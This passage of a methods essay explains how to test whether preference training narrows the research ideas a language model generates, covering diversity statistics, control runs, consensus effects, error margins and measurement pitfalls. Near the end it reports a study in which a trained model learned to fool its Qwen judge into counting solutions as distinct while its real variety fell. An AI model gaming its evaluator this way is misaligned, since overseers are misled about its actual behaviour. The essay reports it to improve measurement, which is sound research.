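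c = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

d'Aliberti and colleagues use 1 − c as their measure of variety. On average, c equals the true probability that two new ideas match, whatever the size of the sample. Its reciprocal, 1/c, estimates the effective number of directions at order 2. In the medical example, with counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1, c is 32/90 and the estimate is 2.8. The figure calculated directly from the shares was 2.4, because that formula also counts each idea as matching itself.

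The reciprocal of c is unstable when a prompt has few matching pairs and infinite when it has none, so it is better to average c over all prompts with equal weight and then take the reciprocal.

Measuring variety across prompts requires a second set of labels that describe each idea's method without its subject, so that retrieval for medical questions and retrieval for legal questions get the same label. The calculation is the same, except that the two ideas in each pair come from different prompts. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) measured both kinds of variety for one collection of papers. Hypotheses about the same paper had a Vendi score of 2.9 when they came from one model and 3.6 when they came from ten, while hypotheses about different papers scored 6.5. Much of that higher score may reflect differences in the papers' subjects, which labels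 without subjects would exclude.

### Controls that separate the possible causes

If the effective number falls from the first checkpoint to the last, the generator became narrower during training. Finding out why requires further comparisons.

A developer can isolate the effect of optimization itself by repeating the training with shuffled preference labels. The developer keeps the same pairs of ideas but picks each winner at random, trains a preference model on these labels, and uses it to train the generator as before. The reward then contains no information about what scientists favor. There is still reason to expect some loss of variety, because d'Aliberti and colleagues found that variety fell even though their reward treated all correct answers equally. They attribute this to the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues described.

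This control can fail in two ways. A preference model trained on random labels may give nearly the same score to every idea, so the developer should rescale its scores to match the spread of scores from the model trained on real labels. The random-label model may also learn an arbitrary bias, such as scoring long proposals higher, so the developer should repeat the run with several shuffles of the labels.

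Best-of-n selection isolates the effect of the preferences. For each prompt, the generator writes n ideas before any preference training, and the real preference model picks the best. This repeats with new ideas until there are 32 winners, which takes 256 ideas per prompt when n is 8. No parameters change, so any loss of variety comes from the preference model's selections. Si and colleagues compared best-of-n with their evolutionary search at equal numbers of ideas, but they measured performance rather than research directions and left out reinforcement learning.

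Selecting the best of n ideas from the untrained generator can imitate only a modest amount of preference training. If no two ideas tie, the KL divergence between the winners and the untrained generator is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 for n = 8 and 3.2 for n = 64. Reaching a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 ideas for each winner. Best-of-n is therefore most useful as a comparison for early checkpoints.

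Runs should also be compared at equal KL distance from the starting model. Otherwise, a run with real labels might look narrower than one with shuffled labels only because it moved farther. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty preserved more variety but produced fewer correct answers. Matching runs by KL distance is imperfect, however, because KL divergence also counts changes in wording.

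Comparing diversity at equal quality addresses the objection that training removed only bad ideas. It also protects against a bias in human judgment. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that people hesitate to call a set of stories diverse when the stories are poor. In that study, people rated sets of stories on five-point scales. One method scored 1.8 for quality and 3.0 for diversity, while another scored 4.0 and 2.8. An automatic measure had rated the low-quality method relatively higher for diversity than people did.

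Quality ratings should come from scientists who do not know each idea's source, not from the preference model used in training. The developer can then compare subsets of ideas from each checkpoint that have the same mix of ratings. If one checkpoint has too few acceptable ideas for a prompt, the developer should drop that prompt for every checkpoint.

A human set of equal size, written for the same prompts, shows whether training moved the generator toward the variety of human ideas or away from it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* stresses that both members of a pair must answer the same prompt, since differences between topics would otherwise count as differences between people. The human set takes the most time of any control. Covering even 10 of the 40 prompts requires 320 ideas, which would take 1,760 hours at the 5.5 hours per idea that experts spent in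 the 2024 study. Shorter proposals would make it more practical.

The following invented results show how the controls work together.

| Set of ideas | Effective number of directions per prompt |
|---|---|
| Generator before preference training | 10 |
| After training with shuffled labels | 8 |
| Best-of-n from the untrained generator | 6 |
| After training with real labels | 4 |
| Human ideas | 9 |

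Optimization alone removes a fifth of the variety here, and selection by the preference model removes two-fifths. If the two effects multiplied, the trained generator would have 4.8 directions, so together they explain most of the fall to 4. The generator started close to the human level of variety and ended at less than half of it.

### Testing for consensus

A preference model can narrow a generator without moving it toward consensus. A research direction can have a high average score because nearly every scientist likes it, or because a few love it and the rest do not. Training has a consensus effect if it favors directions that scientists agree on over directions that divide them, even when the average scores are equal.

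To test for this, at least five scientists should rate each idea in a sample from the untrained generator. For each direction, the developer then calculates the average rating and the raters' disagreement, which is the standard deviation of each idea's ratings, averaged over the direction's ideas. Differences between ideas therefore don't count as disagreement. With five raters, the standard deviation for a single idea is typically off by about a third, but the average over 20 ideas is off by only about 8%.

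The next table uses invented shares to show two possible outcomes.

| Kind of direction | Share before training | Share after, if only the average matters | Share after, if agreement matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| High average, raters agree | 20% | 35% | 55% |
| High average, raters divided | 20% | 35% | 15% |
| Low average, raters agree | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Low average, raters divided | 30% | 15% | 15% |

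The important comparison is between the two high-average rows. If the directions in both rows grow equally, the generator is following the average score. If only the agreed directions grow, there is a consensus effect.

Directions that were already common may grow through the feedback loop alone, so the comparison should use directions with similar starting shares. A direction that looks rare in one sample will also tend to look more common in the next, just by chance. Using half of the ideas generated before preference training to match starting shares and the other half to measure growth avoids this problem.

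Pairwise comparisons can favor a direction that raters agree on over one that divides them, even when the two have equal average ratings. Suppose ten scientists all rate direction A a 7 and direction C a 6, while five rate direction B a 10 and five rate it a 4. A and B both average 7. In pairwise votes, A beats C every time and splits evenly with B, for an average win rate of 75%. B splits evenly with both rivals, so it averages 50%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that pooling raters with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by average win rate. A preference model trained on the pooled votes would therefore favor A over B.

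The developer could train a second generator on average ratings of the same ideas and compare the two at equal KL distance. If the second generator still proposes the directions that divide raters, pooling the votes probably caused the first to lose them.

### How certain a measured change is

In the experiment with an execution reward, 51 of 128 ideas proposed one of two common changes before training, and 119 of 128 did so near the end. The shares are p₁ = 39.8% and p₂ = 93.0%, a rise of 53 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

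√[p₁(1 − p₁)/128 + p₂(1 − p₂)/128] = 4.9 points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 10 points, so the interval runs from roughly 44 to 63.

This interval covers only the random variation from sampling 128 ideas from each of two fixed checkpoints. Sampling a million ideas from each would make it tiny, but they would still come from one training run. Another run would sample different ideas early on, reinforce different ones, and might settle on other directions or stay broader. How much results vary between runs can't be estimated from a single run. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes the same point about single fitted models, and its experiment with synthetic languages fitted 100 models at each sample size.

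Repeated training runs show how much the result varies from run to run. Suppose five runs raised the share by 53, 20, 61, 35 and 48 points (invented figures). The average is 43 and the standard deviation is 16. With five runs, the 95% margin is 2.78 × 16/√5, or 20 points. This is twice the earlier margin, but it applies to the training method rather than to one pair of checkpoints. The shuffled-label control needs repeated runs for the same reason. d'Aliberti and colleagues used five runs per setting and compared methods on runs with matching random seeds.

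A test with many prompts has to account for the similarity of ideas from the same prompt. Suppose a generator produces 32 ideas for each of 40 prompts, and the use of retrieval has a correlation of 0.3 between ideas from the same prompt. The 1,280 ideas then contain about as much information as 1,280/(1 + 31 × 0.3), or 124, independent ones. Treating all 1,280 as independent would make the margin of error less than a third of its proper size.

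The usual solution is to bootstrap over prompts. A program draws 40 prompts at random with replacement and keeps every checkpoint's ideas for each one. It then recalculates the change in variety, repeats this a few thousand times and reports the middle 95% of the results. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* does this for 36 prompts and gets an interval of 2.08 to 2.94 around an average of 2.50 distinct names for GPT-4o.

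Resampling single ideas would also create false duplicates. If all 32 ideas for a prompt had different directions, about 1 in 32 pairs in the resampled set would match only because the program drew the same idea twice. For the measure across prompts, the program should likewise skip pairs from two copies of the same prompt.

### When the average distance barely moves

The test should not rely on the average distance between ideas, which can stay the same even when a generator loses half its directions. In an invented example, a generator has 20 equally likely directions for each prompt before training and 10 afterward. Two ideas are 0.25 apart if they share a direction. If they don't, they are 0.60 apart before training and 0.62 afterward, because the surviving directions lie slightly farther apart. The average distance is about 0.58 both before and after training.

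| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two ideas share a direction | 5% | 10% |
| Effective number of directions | 20 | 10 |
| Average distance between ideas | 0.583 | 0.583 |

The average distance is the same to three decimal places, although half of the directions have disappeared. The loss would be easy to detect with labels. With 32 ideas for each of 40 such prompts, the margin of error on the chance of a match would be about 0.3 points before training and 0.4 points afterward. Real prompts differ in how many directions they allow, which would widen these margins.

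Something similar happens with real texts. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The mean distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the model essays, while the Vendi scores were 89.0 and 83.8. Graph Entropy, which Su and colleagues recommend when no one aspect of diversity matters most, barely differed, at 5,539.1 and 5,538.9. Su and colleagues tested only whether measures rank sets in the right order, so a measure that does well in their tests can still produce differences too small to interpret.

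Embedding measures remain useful for choosing which checkpoints' ideas people should read. In a study of multi-agent discussions by Chen and colleagues, five experts compared sets of research proposals, and the Vendi score matched their judgment of which set was more diverse in 87% of cases. Agreement could be lower for neighboring checkpoints, whose ideas differ less.

### Ways the test can mislead

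If the template for rewriting ideas is long, the text it adds to every idea can keep embedding measures from detecting a real loss of diversity, much as scaffolding did in the mathematics solutions. The developer can check for this by rewriting pairs of ideas that readers have already judged to be different. If their embeddings end up as close together as those of pairs with the same research direction, the template is too long or the rewriter removes too much.

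Coarse labels can also hide a loss of diversity. Suppose 20 directions belong to five method families of four directions each, and training removes two from every family. The number of directions halves, but the families remain equally common, so their effective number stays at 5. With very fine labels, rewordings count as new directions. Labeling the ideas at two levels of detail shows whether the result depends on the choice of labels. d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated their analysis with coarser definitions of a distinct solution, and most of their findings held, although the results for Python programs changed more than the others.

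A low sampling temperature can exaggerate a loss of diversity or hide it. Suppose training changes the shares of four directions from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%. At a temperature of 1, the effective number of directions at order 2 falls from 3.3 to 1.9, a loss of 44%. At 0.5, if each direction behaves like a single choice, it falls from 2.5 to 1.2, a loss of 53%. Near zero, the model gives only its most common direction both before and after training, so the measured loss is zero.

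The most serious risk is using a judge that shares the generator's tendencies. Lee and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with a bonus for correct solutions whose approach was rare in the batch, using a Qwen model to judge which solutions shared an approach. The number of approaches fell by 18% during training when counted by the Qwen judge, but by 38% when counted by GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training. The model had learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge classified as different, and by GPT-5.2's count it ended up with fewer approaches than a model trained without the bonus.

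A judge that took no part in training can still share the generator's blind spots, for example if both come from the same model family. Lee and colleagues repeated their main analysis with Claude Sonnet 5 and reached the same conclusions. This is a sensible check for research ideas too, but two language models can make the same mistake, so the blind human sample should include pairs on which the models agree.
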